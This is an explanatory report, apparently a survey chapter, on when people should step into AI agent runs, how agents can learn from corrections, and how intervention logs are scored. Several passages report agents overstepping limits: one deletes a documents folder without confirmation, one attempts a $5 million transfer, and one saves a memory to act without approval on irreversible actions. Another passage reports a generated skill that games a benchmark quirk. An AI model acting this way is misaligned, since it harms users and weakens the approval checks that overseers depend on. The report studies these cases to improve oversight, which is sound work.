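Intervening raises the success rate only if *p*, the probability that the agent would fail alone, is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*), where *r* is the share of failures that intervention rescues and *d* is the share of successes it breaks. In a pilot test on simulated household tasks, the model Qwen-3-8B failed about 89% of the time alone. The interventions rescued about 12% of its failures and broke about 56% of its successes. The threshold was 0.56/0.68, or 82%, so intervening raised the success rate by between four and five percentage points. If the agent had failed only half the time, intervening with the same rescue and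 break rates would have lowered its success rate by 22 points.

A person should usually have a better ratio of rescues to breakages than this critic, which could warn the agent but not tell it what to do instead. But people also raise false alarms, and agents tend to believe them. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), agents damaged correct work after users told them it was wrong. When the harness blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence from its workspace or the user confirmed a second time, over-correction fell by about 72%.

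### What can waiting cost?

*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) tested how long an agent should keep trying before it asks for help. The agent plays the video game Minecraft and calls a human expert after too many consecutive failures, where a failure means running out of time on part of a task. The experts were ten people with experience of the game. On hard tasks, the agent succeeded 10% of the time alone and 82% with an expert, who was busy for 6.3% of the total time.

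The researchers then varied the number of failures allowed on two tasks. The agent always succeeded at making a wooden sword with a limit of up to five failures, but its success rate at making a stone pickaxe fell sharply once the limit went above three. Raising the pickaxe limit from one failure to three cut the expert's share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%. This drop overstates the labour saved, because the expert's share also falls when the agent spends more time failing. The expert's own time levelled off at 50 to 60 seconds, however many failures the researchers allowed.

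The best limit differed even between two tasks in the same game, so three failures is not a general rule. The cause of the failures is more useful to know. The agent lacked two facts, that it needed a pickaxe to mine stone and that digging down is the best way to find stone. Retrying was unlikely to teach it either one, and the longer it continued, the more likely it was to get trapped.

The way an agent asks for help also affects how long experts spend on a task and how often it succeeds. In the main experiment, a language model asked the experts questions and turned their answers into a plan. When the experts instead got only a log of the agent's actions, they spent 310 seconds on each hard task, up from 79, and the success rate fell to 68%.

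A late correction also leaves more work to search through and redo. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it has about a 60% chance of completing ten steps without an error. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy et al., 2025) presents a model for scheduling checks during a run. The model compares the time a person spends on each check with the expected time to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. In a study with 48 people, scheduled checks reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

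Those participants supervised a simulated agent with a fixed error rate. The model also assumes that an agent never recovers from an error by itself, which was false for about half the errors in ReInBench. It will therefore tend to schedule too many checks for an agent that recovers well. But counting on recovery is also risky. In a preliminary study, three people reviewing an agent's attempt at the cooking game Overcooked missed its first error because they expected the agent to correct itself later.

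### Step in at the first error, or wait until the agent is stuck?

If people had stepped in at every error in ReInBench, 725 of the 1,403 interventions would have been unnecessary because the agent recovered on its own. Such early help can still be worthwhile if the corrections are good and the person's time costs little. Suppose, using invented rates, that a correction would resolve 60% of the errors that lasted and derail 10% of the recoveries. Stepping in every time would then resolve about 407 more errors and spoil about 73 recoveries.

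The bigger problem is that people can only step in at the first error they notice. In the programming study, participants left most of the silent defects in place. If an airline told its staff to correct every error immediately, they would still miss many, and the airline would also have to pay for constant monitoring.

Waiting until the agent is stuck takes less of the operator's attention, because loops and timeouts are easy to detect. This works for the wooden sword and for many of the slips in ReInBench, but it fails when the agent makes a mistake without getting stuck. The agent that estimated the aquarium's youth price finished and gave an answer, so an operator waiting for it to get stuck would never have stepped in.

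A better approach is for the operator to decide when to step in based on the type of error. If the agent has typed into the wrong field, the operator can wait a few steps, since agents often fix such mistakes and the delay does little harm. If the agent lacks a fact, rule or preference that it can't look up, the operator should supply it immediately. This advice combines results from different agents and tasks, and it still needs a direct test.

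### Errors that cannot be undone

Waiting is a bad idea when the next action is irreversible. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can limit every later correction. The agent may also give no warning before it acts. In one test in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), agents had to cancel something when more than one record matched the request. In 63% of the runs where the model Qwen3.5-27B went ahead, its final message mentioned the other match, but the cancellation had already gone through, so a person who stepped in at the first visible sign of trouble would have been too late.

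*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a worse case, in which the instructions began with archiving a single file and ended with permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash carried them out without asking for confirmation and reported success. In another case, an agent attempted a $5 million transfer, which failed only because the account didn't have enough money.

For such actions, a person has to step in before an error is visible. Developers already do some of this. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) set limits in advance and planned work with their agents, and they also monitored and reviewed the work.

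The harness should enforce approval for irreversible actions, because an agent can learn to stop asking. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user told an agent that it needn't check before deleting one file from a development machine. The agent saved a note to act without approval in future, "even for irreversible actions". Approval also only prevents a mistake if the person notices it, so the request should show the details they need to spot it. For example, before cancelling a booking, the agent should show the customer which booking it has chosen and any others that match.

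## How can a correction teach an agent for later tasks?

Re-teaching means storing a correction for later tasks. The correction can become text the agent reads, a workflow it follows, or training data that changes the model.

When the customer answers a business-class proposal for booking M05KNL with "economy, please", the airline could use that correction to teach the agent in three ways. It could store the rule suggested earlier, to ask about the cabin whenever a customer wants the cheapest flight. Alternatively, an employee could make the change on screen while software records each step, including the question about the cabin, and the agent could follow those steps for other customers. The airline could also save the conversation up to the agent's mistake, label the cabin question as the right next action, and train the model on this and many similar examples.

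An agent can learn from a correction through a written rule, a recorded workflow, or training. A written rule is the easiest to inspect and delete. A recorded workflow can capture habits that people find hard to put into words. Training needs the most examples, and a trained lesson is harder to remove than a written rule, but the agent doesn't have to look up the right note before it acts.

### Rules and memories

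When a customer corrects a booking with "Economy, please", it can be unclear how the correction applies to later bookings. The customer might want economy on this trip only or on every trip. The agent might also learn that anyone who asks for the cheapest flight wants economy, or that it should ask. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the correction's reach. In its example, a robot sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and a person objects, "Not there." The person may want drinks kept away from laptops or away from edges. If the laptop is later moved to the middle of the table, the glass's original spot is fine under the first rule but wrong under the second.

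An agent that applies a correction too narrowly repeats its mistake with the next customer, while one that applies it too widely stops doing things that were right. The agent in the previous section applied a correction far too widely when it stopped seeking approval altogether after a user excused it from asking about one file.

One remedy is to store each correction with the conditions for using it, as *COUNTERMEM* (2026) does for agents that write database queries. Suppose a user asks for people aged at least 18 and the agent writes "age > 18", which leaves out the 18-year-olds. The system tries "age >= 18" on the same database. If the result improves, it saves both versions, their results and the condition for using the correction, which is that the request includes the boundary value. The agent can use this record for a later request containing "at least", but should not use it for a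 request for people strictly above 18. Before the agent acts on a new task, a trained selector picks one record or none.

The gains from such memories can be modest. *Causal Episodic Memory for Feedback-Driven Agent Repair* (Vo, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a query-writing agent. Both started from the same first attempts and had the same number of tries at repair, but only one could look up successful and unsuccessful repairs from earlier questions. The memory raised accuracy from 66.34% to 69.79% on one benchmark and from 47.35% to 48.44% on another. Each correction was confirmed against the benchmark's answers before the agent could reuse it. An airline has no answer key, so an employee would have to check what goes into the memory.

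Zhang and colleagues tested a way to choose between specific memories and general rules. If their simulated robot has already received a verdict on an action in a nearly identical scene, the system uses that verdict. Otherwise it combines predictions from memory, a large set of possible rules and a simple statistical model, giving more weight to whichever has best predicted past feedback. The score is 1 for an acceptable action, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for doing nothing. On 150 new sites, this method averaged 0.564 per job in new situations, compared with 0.490 for a plain memory of past corrections. When situations repeated, the scores were 0.650 and 0.597. In a separate study, rules without memory did worse than plain memory on repeated situations, so rules seem to help in new situations and memory in repeated ones.

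Stored corrections go out of date, and the combined method handled this badly. When the requirement changed without warning and old situations came back, it scored 0.298, slightly below plain memory's 0.317. In one demonstration, a robot had learned to put a bowl on a white plate. After the rule changed to the blue plate, it made three wrong placements without asking anyone, because its confidence in the old rule was still too high to trigger a question. An airline that changes its cabin policy would have to find and delete the old rule rather than rely on the agent to detect the change.

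A program generated all the feedback in these experiments. The same group had also found it hard to show that one kind of repair memory is better than another. In an earlier simulation, a robot arm emptied a container. When its usual grip failed on a slippery object, it could carry on or grasp the object by the rim. One memory design completed 40 of 48 tasks and another completed 39, and the maximum possible was 43. In a later replay, adding a component to judge whether a remembered repair applied reduced completions from 41 to 32 of 48, because the component withheld useful repairs.

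After the conditions changed, the robot succeeded in all 16 slippery cases when its memory continued to learn, and failed in all 16 when the same memory was frozen before the change. Remembering therefore mattered, but the test revealed little about when a lesson should apply, because the robot had only two possible actions and met only a handful of situations. A useful test of re-teaching needs cases in which the stored correction would be wrong.

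### Demonstrations

People often know how to do a task but struggle to describe it. In programming by demonstration, a person performs the task and software turns the recording into a reusable procedure. Older tools replayed the recorded clicks and often broke when a web page changed. A language model can instead work out the purpose of each group of clicks and find another way to achieve it.

*ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that records a user's clicks, typing and page visits. Language models turn this recording into a diagram of subtasks, each with its own agent and plain-English instructions. The user can add, delete, reconnect or re-record subtasks. To reuse the workflow on a later task, the user describes what is different, such as a new phone brand to research. One model then replaces the specific values in the old workflow with placeholders, and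 another fills in the new values.

A workflow's placeholders determine which later tasks it can handle. If an employee demonstrates the M05KNL change and the software treats "economy" as fixed, every later customer ends up in economy. If the software makes the cabin a placeholder instead, the agent has to find out which cabin each customer wants.

Twelve people tried the system. Each did one task by demonstration, one by prompting a single agent and one by building a workflow by hand. The table shows how many were satisfied with the result of their first attempt.

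| Task | Demonstration | Prompt | Workflow built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing social media posts | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Planning a weekend trip | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Gathering news on visa policy | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Total | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Demonstration beat prompting only on the social media task, and workflows built by hand did slightly better than either. Participants still preferred demonstration, rating the overall experience on the two harder tasks 6.13 out of 7, compared with 4.00 for prompting. All 12 also adapted their demonstrated workflow to a similar task, such as a trip to another city, within two attempts. However, nobody tried the similar tasks with the other two methods, so a fresh prompt might have worked as well.

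The way software presents a recording to the agent may also matter. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 recordings for 85 tasks in Google Slides. For a task such as making a title bold and 36-point, a flat recording lists seven clicks and keystrokes, while a hierarchical one groups them under three headings: select the title, apply bold, and set the font size. The agent attempted each task three times and passed if at least two attempts succeeded.

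On the 43 tasks with vague descriptions, such as making a slide look more professional, the agent passed 33 without a recording (76.7%), 37 with a flat list of recorded actions (86.0%) and 39 with a hierarchical recording that grouped the actions (90.7%). On the 42 tasks with precise descriptions, recordings made no real difference. The improvement from no recording to a hierarchical one was statistically significant, but the advantage of hierarchical over flat recordings was only two tasks. Across all 85 tasks, the agent passed three with the hierarchical recording that it failed with the flat one, and the reverse happened on one task. That difference could easily be chance.

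The experiment also doesn't test the hardest part of re-teaching, which is getting the agent to apply a demonstration to a different task. Every recording showed how to do the same task that the agent then attempted. In one task, the agent had to add contact details to a slide with no text area. Without help, it tried to write in a text area that didn't exist, while the recording contained the keystrokes for creating one. The result shows that the agent can follow a demonstration, which is necessary for learning from one.

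*ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) tested reuse on different tasks, though without human demonstrations. The agent attempts a web task and each of its variations five times. A language model then uses the successes and failures to write a workflow, with checks at the points where runs went wrong and fallback actions for when a check fails. On a hotel site, for instance, the agent had pressed the "+" next to "children" when it needed to add adults, so a check on the number of adults would catch the mistake. On fifteen tasks and their variations, the workflows raised the success rate from 24.2% to 70.1%.

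Some of this gain probably comes from having any record of a successful run. In a preliminary test on six tasks and their variations, the agent succeeded 27.9% of the time on its own, 61.4% with a log of an earlier success and 68.1% with a plan from Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype described earlier. The method still saves people a lot of work. When six people examined three failed tasks each, they spent about 15 minutes finding the problems and about another 15 writing guidance.

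### Training on corrected runs

The simplest way to train an agent on human work is behaviour cloning, which means recording experts and training the model to choose the same actions. A well-known weakness is that experts rarely make the agent's mistakes, so their recordings rarely show how to recover from them. If the airline trained its agent only on bookings by its best employees, the training data might never include a conversation in which the wrong cabin is already in the database.

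One mistake can then lead to many others. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) bound this effect in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let *ε* be the probability that the trained agent makes a mistake in a situation that the expert would have reached, and let *T* be the number of steps in a run. When the agent acts by itself, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as *T*²*ε*. *T* is squared because a mistake can happen at any step and can lead to mistakes at every step after it.

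For example, suppose the agent has a 1% chance of a first mistake at each step and gets everything wrong afterwards. A run of 20 steps would contain about 2 wrong steps on average, and a run of 40 steps about 7. If the agent could recover immediately, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert now supplies the right actions for situations that the agent reaches through its own behaviour:

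1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first version of the agent on those runs.
2. Let the agent attempt the task. In early rounds, the expert can control some steps at random, with a probability that shrinks from round to round.
3. For every situation that comes up, record what the expert would do there, even if the agent did something else.
4. Add these pairs of situations and actions to all the earlier ones.
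5. Train a new version of the agent on the whole collection, then repeat from step 2.
6. After the last round, keep the version that performs best in separate validation runs.

In the airline example, the agent wrongly saves a business-class change, and the expert notes that the right next step is to apologise and ask about the cabin. The mistake and the expert's next step go into the training data together. The agent may still save the wrong change in a later run, but it now has an example of how to correct it.

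Under certain assumptions, the extra cost of the agent's mistakes then grows in proportion to *uTε*, where *ε* is now the error rate in situations the agent itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover in a few steps, *u* is small and DAgger's guarantee is much better than that of behaviour cloning. If the mistake is irreversible, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the advantage disappears. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds that the guarantee assumes the agent can learn the right actions in the situations it visits, and doesn't ensure good performance from limited data.

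DAgger is awkward when the expert is a person, because the expert has to name the right action at every step without being in control. A driver whose steering wheel doesn't steer the car gets no feedback and may start to oversteer. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the person decide when to take over. The agent drives until the person sees it getting into danger. The person then takes full control, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the agent. Only the person's actions during these takeovers go into the training data, and the agent retrains after each round.

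The test task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, both in simulation and with a real car among simulated obstacles. Each method started from the same agent, trained on 10,000 recorded actions, and then went through five rounds with up to 2,000 more. In simulation, the human-gated version learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behaviour cloning, and had fewer collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, perhaps because sharing control made the human driver's corrections worse.

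This human-gated method would suit the takeovers in CowPilot, but it requires someone who quickly recognises trouble. The people in the previous section who missed most of the silent programming defects would have produced no training data about the ones they missed, so an agent could repeat the same mistakes for many rounds. The method also takes a lot of attention, and *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) criticises it for doing nothing to limit how often people have to step in. Its alternative is to predict when a person would intervene and ask for help at those points, less often as the agent improves. ThriftyDAgger, which *Physical AI* also describes, asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or the task seems likely to fail.

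### When the teacher is another model

Recent work applies DAgger to language-model agents, but the teacher is usually a stronger model. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to fix software, with a 30-billion-parameter model as the teacher. Student and teacher took turns at random within each run, and the teacher supplied the right action at every turn, including the student's. The students solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard software problem set. These scores were 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points higher than with the best other training method the researchers tried.

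A person could hardly do that teacher's job, because the training set contained 2,338 tasks and the teacher had to respond at every turn of every run, even when the student was doing well.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tested a cheaper method that is closer to human repair. The student starts a task, and at a random point the teacher takes over for only a few steps. The researchers compared this with collecting additional complete demonstrations, and counted the cost of everything the teacher produced, including discarded work. The short takeovers gave better results than the best set of complete demonstrations, at 20% lower cost on a set of research questions and 83% lower cost on a set of command-line tasks. On the research questions, most of the benefit came from the first two or three steps.

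In another version, the teacher took over only in runs that the student had failed, and the researchers kept only the continuations that succeeded. Training on these gave about the same accuracy on the research questions as training on continuations of all kinds of runs, and the teacher cost 30% less. If the same holds for people, a company could get useful training data from the repairs its operators already make. A person can also start at the mistake, whereas this teacher started at a random step.

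Nobody knows yet how much of the savings would remain with human teachers. Some of a model's compute goes to processing the whole run before its first step, and the long reading times in the AGDebugger study suggest that a person also needs considerable time to read the run. It may therefore make sense for someone who has read it to contribute several steps, even if the agent could continue alone after one.

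### How a stored lesson can do harm

A lesson that helps one agent can make another perform much worse. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested reusable written instructions, which they call skills, with four models, four levels of harness and nine benchmarks. They changed one thing at a time across 718,848 runs, so they could separate a skill's effect from the effects of the model and harness.

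In the most striking case, researchers took a skill that a program had optimised for the small model Qwen3.5-9B and gave it unchanged to the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. On questions that came with the necessary source text, the stronger model's score fell from 62.0% to 13.6%. A correct answer still appeared in 74.1% of its responses, compared with 76.8% without the skill, but the skill made it fill the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts, which the checker marked wrong. A better harness, with error messages and a chance to revise, didn't help.

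A new harness can also make a skill unnecessary. On one reading test, an 18-word skill with the instruction to give the shortest possible answer raised the small model's score by 66.2 points. Once the harness included an instruction to answer briefly and returned errors, the skill added only 2.2 points. Jin and colleagues recommend putting anything that code can check into the harness and using skills for what the harness can't detect. In one of their examples, an agent made a payment although a required condition had not been met, and no error appeared. A skill with the instruction to check the condition first still helped with most versions of the harness.

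The skills in this study came from the models' own runs, and they rarely did better than a few lines written by a person. One method started from a short human-written skill and failed to improve on it in five of seven benchmarks. The human-written skills that it kept were 17 to 85 words long and typically added 4% to the amount of text the model processed. An evolved skill for a mathematics benchmark had 2,603 words and added 195%. Two clear sentences written by an operator after a failure are therefore hard to beat, at least with these methods.

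A skill can't supply a fact that nobody gave the agent. On a set of obscure factual questions, the small model answered 5.0% correctly alone and 6.3% with a skill built from facts in its training tasks. A skill telling it to request facts it couldn't recall cut wrong answers from 263 to 45, but accuracy fell to 2.0% because the model declined to guess. When a search system answered those requests, accuracy rose to 60.0%. Likewise, the airline's new rule can teach the agent to ask about the cabin, but the next booking will succeed only if a customer is there to answer.

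### How to test whether the agent has learned

If M05KNL succeeds after the airline stores the correction, the agent may simply have copied the answer. The airline needs to test the agent on bookings that played no part in the correction, and compare it with an otherwise identical agent that doesn't have the correction. It could use bookings like these:

| New booking | What the agent should do | What a failure would suggest |
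|---|---|---|
| A different customer wants the cheapest flight and names no cabin | Ask about the cabin | The agent memorised one case |
| A customer wants the cheapest business-class seat | Search business class without asking again | The correction reaches too far |
| A customer wants to cancel a trip or add a bag | Perform as well as before | The correction damaged something else |

The stored correction must not contain the answers to the test. A note to "ask about the cabin" is a lesson, but a note listing the customer's two preferred flights gives the answer away if M05KNL or a near copy of it appears in the test. An agent should also have access only to corrections from tasks that came before the one it is attempting, a rule Vo and colleagues enforced in their study of database queries.

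*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test along these lines. An agent attempts 2,000 office tasks or 1,800 AI research tasks in sequence, each only once, and receives a single score and comment on each from a simulated user. The main measure is the average difference between its score and that of a frozen copy of the original agent on the same tasks. Afterwards, the agent attempts 200 new tasks in each area, and the researchers check whether its general abilities have suffered. They also removed tasks whose materials gave away the answer and hid the grading criteria from the agent.

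In the study's best method, the agent used its idle time after each task to make further attempts in saved copies of the workspace. It scored these attempts itself, using the user's one comment as a guide, and trained on the results. This method improved the agent more than the alternatives did on both current and new tasks, and it preserved the agent's general abilities. The user was simulated and could see the grading criteria, so its comments were probably more reliable than a busy customer's would be.

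Even new tasks can make an agent seem to have learned more than it has if they share a quirk with the old ones. In Jin and colleagues' mathematics benchmark, one particular answer option was correct whenever it appeared, and the evolved skill included a rule for picking it. On the 53 test questions with that option, the small model's accuracy rose from 11.2% to 71.5%, while on the other 71 it fell from 52.7% to 43.7%. Overall accuracy rose from about 35% to 56%, which on its own would look like excellent learning. The airline could make a similar mistake if nearly all its test customers wanted economy, because an agent that always booked economy would score well without asking customers which class they wanted.

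## What should be logged, and how is human help scored?

To find out whether human repair is worth its cost, a company needs to record what people did, how long it took and whether the tasks succeeded. There are many ways to score this record, and they can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

### What a log entry should contain

The log entry below is for an invented repair of the failed airline run. The times and the version number are invented too.

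| Field | Entry for booking M05KNL |
|---|---|
| Model and harness | GPT-4.1; airline harness, version 12 |
| Who acted | An airline employee, without a request from the agent |
| When | 14:06, just after the agent saved the change |
| What the person saw | The customer's request, the agent's actions and the saved booking |
| Why they stepped in | Wrong cabin, and no approval from the customer |
| Kind of help | Judgement from the employee; information and permission from the customer |
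| What they changed | Sent the agent a message: economy on flights HAT110 and HAT172, approved by the customer |
| Minutes spent | Employee: 3 watching, 2 asking the customer, 1 writing. Customer: 2 |
| Control returned? | Yes, and the agent corrected the booking |
| Result | Failing before the message, passed afterwards |

Software can fill in several of these fields. For the CowCorpus dataset, Guo and colleagues recorded every action, its time, whether the person or the agent took it, and a snapshot of the web page. Someone usually has to add the reason for an intervention, and without it the log is easy to misread. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by cause. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. But about a fifth don't imply that the agent made a mistake, because the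 user had already received enough help, wanted to do the next step personally, or had changed the requirements.

The kind of help also needs its own field in the log, because people rarely take over the agent's work. *Atria Dawn* (2026) asked participants to recall the most serious difficulty in each of their tasks. Of 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty, 76.0% moved forward through human help and 23.0% through the agent's own recovery. People mostly added context or clarified requirements (35.2%), or diagnosed the problem or changed the method (34.7%). Takeovers accounted for 0.7%. These figures depend on people's memories, but a log that counted only takeovers would miss most of the help.

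Watching time is easy to leave out of a log, but it can be most of the time a person spends on a run. On CowCorpus's benchmark tasks, the person's own actions took 23.9 seconds on average and the agent's took 93.1. Someone who watched the whole run therefore spent 117 seconds on it, almost five times as long as their own actions took. Operators may also watch several runs at once. More than 60% of people who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run several tasks at the same time at some point in the day, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). If an operator watches three runs at once for six minutes, the log should assign two minutes to each run, so that the total is six minutes rather than eighteen.

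For the same reason, the log needs a row for every run, including runs where nobody stepped in. Otherwise it omits the time people spent watching successful runs and any failures they overlooked.

The harness version matters because a change to the harness can be mistaken for a better model. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) describes agents that asked a question, received the answer and then asked again in 45% to 67% of episodes. The harness had not shown the agents their earlier question. Once it did, both retested models stopped repeating the question. A company that made the same fix would see far fewer interventions with the same model.

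### The measures

These are the main ways to score a log. *N* is the number of tasks.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Success with help | tasks solved, with or without an intervention / *N* |
| Success without any intervention | tasks solved in which nobody intervened / *N* |
| Intervention frequency | interventions / all steps |
| Share of human steps | human steps / (human steps + agent steps) |
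| Handback rate | interventions after which the agent acts again / all interventions |
| Rescue rate | tasks that fail without help and succeed with it / tasks that fail without help |
| Net gain | (tasks rescued − tasks broken) / *N* |
| Human minutes per solved task | all human minutes / tasks solved |
| Burden | (*W* + 2*I*) / *N*, where *W* is the number of tasks watched and *I* the number of interventions |

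Guo and colleagues treat an unbroken stretch of human control as one intervention, so a single click and a twenty-step takeover count equally toward intervention frequency. The share of human steps reflects the difference, but researchers calculate it in different ways, so the formula needs checking before two studies are compared. Guo and colleagues divide human steps by agent steps. With their averages of 1.6 human and 7.1 agent steps per benchmark task, that gives about 23%, while dividing by all steps gives 18%. Wu and colleagues even report two different shares, 32.2% and 22%, for GPT-4.1 on the same coding tasks with the same level of human involvement.

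The handback rate is also crude because it counts a handback if the agent takes even one more action. It therefore counts an employee who makes the whole booking and leaves the agent to say goodbye as having handed back control.

The share of runs that succeed without any intervention is a different measure from the agent's success rate when it works alone. People sometimes step into runs that would have succeeded anyway, which lowers only the first figure. An agent that expects help may also stop and ask a question where it would otherwise have guessed correctly.

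Calculating the rescue rate and net gain requires runs without help as well as assisted runs. The rescue rate can be positive even when the net gain is negative, because it doesn't count tasks that the help breaks. On the 31 airline tasks in HAS-Bench, GPT-4.1 solved five (16.1%) without help and three (9.7%) with a simulated customer. Two of the 26 original failures became successes, a rescue rate of 7.7%, so four of the five original successes must have become failures. The net gain was (2 − 4)/31, or −6.5%. Some of the rescued or broken tasks might have changed result on a rerun without help.

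When every task is run once with help and once without, the net gain is the difference between the two success rates. This equals *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*, the expression from the earlier discussion of the harm an interruption can do.

### Burden, and how its inventors tested it

Most of these measures don't count the work of watching a task. *Human Interventions as Labels* includes it in its burden measure, which counts one unit for each task someone watches and two more for each intervention.

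Zavattari and colleagues used it to study agents that ask unnecessary questions. In each episode, a small language model received a one-line request, such as shipping the draft addressed to Sam, and a list of three items. It had to name an item to act on or ask a question. Paired episodes used the same request with different lists, so the request was clear in one and ambiguous in the other. The researchers screened thirteen model families and kept the five that sometimes acted and sometimes asked when the request was clear. Four of them asked an unnecessary question in 84% to 90% of clear cases, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so in 36%.

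The overseer was a program that already knew the right answer, not a person. To calculate the burden, the researchers gave it limited attention and a trust score *t*, starting at 0.5. It watched each episode with probability 1 − *t*. After an intervention, *t* fell to zero, so the program always watched the next episode. After each good episode it watched, *t* rose by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.95.

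The main results came from the models' internal activations, where the researchers found a direction in each model that separated asking from acting. Shifting the activations along this direction at a single layer turned between 72% and 100% of the unnecessary questions into actions, depending on the model. Shifts in random directions changed at most one case in 74. In four of the five families, the activations also showed that the model had correctly classified the request as clear but asked anyway, so better detection of ambiguity would not have helped. The exception was Phi-4, which seemed less certain when it asked.

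The researchers then built a program that shifted the model's activations only when the request seemed clear and the model was about to ask a question. They tested it on Qwen2.5-3B with three sets of 200 new episodes. Interventions fell from 67 to 9, 65 to 0 and 72 to 2, and the burden fell by 73%, 91% and 87%. Total failures, including those the overseer did not watch, fell from 91 to 24, 86 to 17 and 95 to 16. Simply telling the model not to ask unnecessary questions increased the burden in all three sets.

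Making the change permanent through training was less predictable. On Qwen, training only the layers involved in the decision worked in all three trials, while training every layer on the same corrections also suppressed too many necessary questions. On the other four model families, training every layer met the researchers' criteria in nine of ten trials, and training only the layers involved in the decision met them in one. The researchers had written two rules in advance to predict which method would work, and both failed.

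An independent human annotator judged 60 episodes without knowing which ones used the new program, and found 81% fewer cases that needed an intervention, compared with the automated overseer's figure of 87% for the same episodes. Nobody checked whether real supervisors' trust rises and falls as it does in the program, which heavily affects the burden. When the researchers repeated the calculation for one set with 1,000 different random choices of what to watch, the reduction ranged from 45% to 95%.

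A trial with Phi-4 shows that burden and reliability can change by different amounts. Before training, the overseer watched 61 of 200 episodes and intervened in 10, giving a burden of (61 + 2 × 10)/200 = 0.405. Afterwards, it watched 48 and intervened in 5, giving 0.290. The burden fell by 28%, while total failures fell by 64%, from 28 to 10. Most of the burden came from watching, and the overseer was slow to regain trust in the agent.

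A more serious weakness is that the formula doesn't count failures nobody watches. An operator who stops watching has a burden of zero, whatever the agent does. The formula also weights every intervention equally. In the Qwen test, the new program slightly increased the number of times the model acted on an ambiguous request, from 8 to 11 in one set. The formula weights that error the same as an unnecessary question, though an airline would much rather answer a needless question than refund a wrong booking. Burden is useful for comparing two versions of an agent under the same pattern of supervision, but a company should report total failures beside it, as Zavattari and colleagues do.

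### Two systems, two rankings

Suppose an airline tries two systems on 100 tasks each. System A solves 90 tasks, with 40 interventions of 10 minutes each. System B solves 85, with 20 takeovers of 30 minutes each.

To calculate the other measures, suppose each intervention concerns a different task and each system's log contains 2,000 steps. A's operators send one message and let the agent continue, and 35 of the 40 tasks succeed. B's operators carry out the last 15 steps themselves and always succeed. Somebody watches every task at least briefly.

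| Measure | System A | System B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with help | 90% | 85% | A |
| Success without any intervention | 55% | 65% | B |
| Intervention frequency | 2% | 1% | B |
| Share of human steps | 2% | 15% | A |
| Handback rate | 100% | 0% | A |
| Minutes of intervention per solved task | 4.4 | 7.1 | A |
| Burden | 1.8 | 1.4 | B |

Someone advertising B could truthfully claim that it needs half as many interventions as A, even though B solves fewer tasks and its interventions take 600 minutes, compared with 400 for A's.

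Including watching time could change which system needs fewer operator minutes per solved task. Suppose B alerts an operator whenever it is stuck, so watching it takes almost no time, while A's operators have to watch each task for two and a half minutes to know when to send a message. A then takes 650 operator minutes, or 7.2 per solved task, slightly more than B.

The table also hides the failures that nobody tried to repair. A fails 5 of the 60 tasks in which nobody intervenes, and B fails 15 of 80. If those failures are wrong bookings that customers discover at the airport, they may matter more than anything in the table. The airline can estimate how many there are by carefully checking a random sample of the runs in which nobody intervened.

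Calculating rescue rate and net gain requires further runs without help. Suppose agent A solves 60 of 100 tasks alone and agent B solves 75, and help never breaks a success. If A's net gain is 30 percentage points and B's is 10, their rescue rates are 75% and 40%. A scores higher on both measures even though B solves more tasks alone, partly because a weaker agent leaves more failures to rescue.

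Which measure to use depends on the decision. An airline that wants to run the system overnight without staff should look at the success rate without help. For staffed hours, it needs the success rate with help and the total human minutes, and it has to decide how much an extra solved task is worth. The number of interventions alone is not enough for either decision.

### Why fewer interventions need not mean a better agent

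An intervention happens only if someone is watching, notices a problem and decides to act. The number of interventions can therefore fall because the agent has improved, but also because people watch less, give it easier tasks or miss its errors. In the earlier programming study, the agent would have looked more independent if participants had noticed fewer problems.

These causes are hard to separate in Anthropic's internal data. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and the success rate on the staff's most difficult tasks doubled. The agent probably improved, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the 39% fall came from that, because the model, the product, the users' habits and the tasks could all have changed over those months. Claude also judged whether each session had succeeded,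 and the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention average covers sessions in general.

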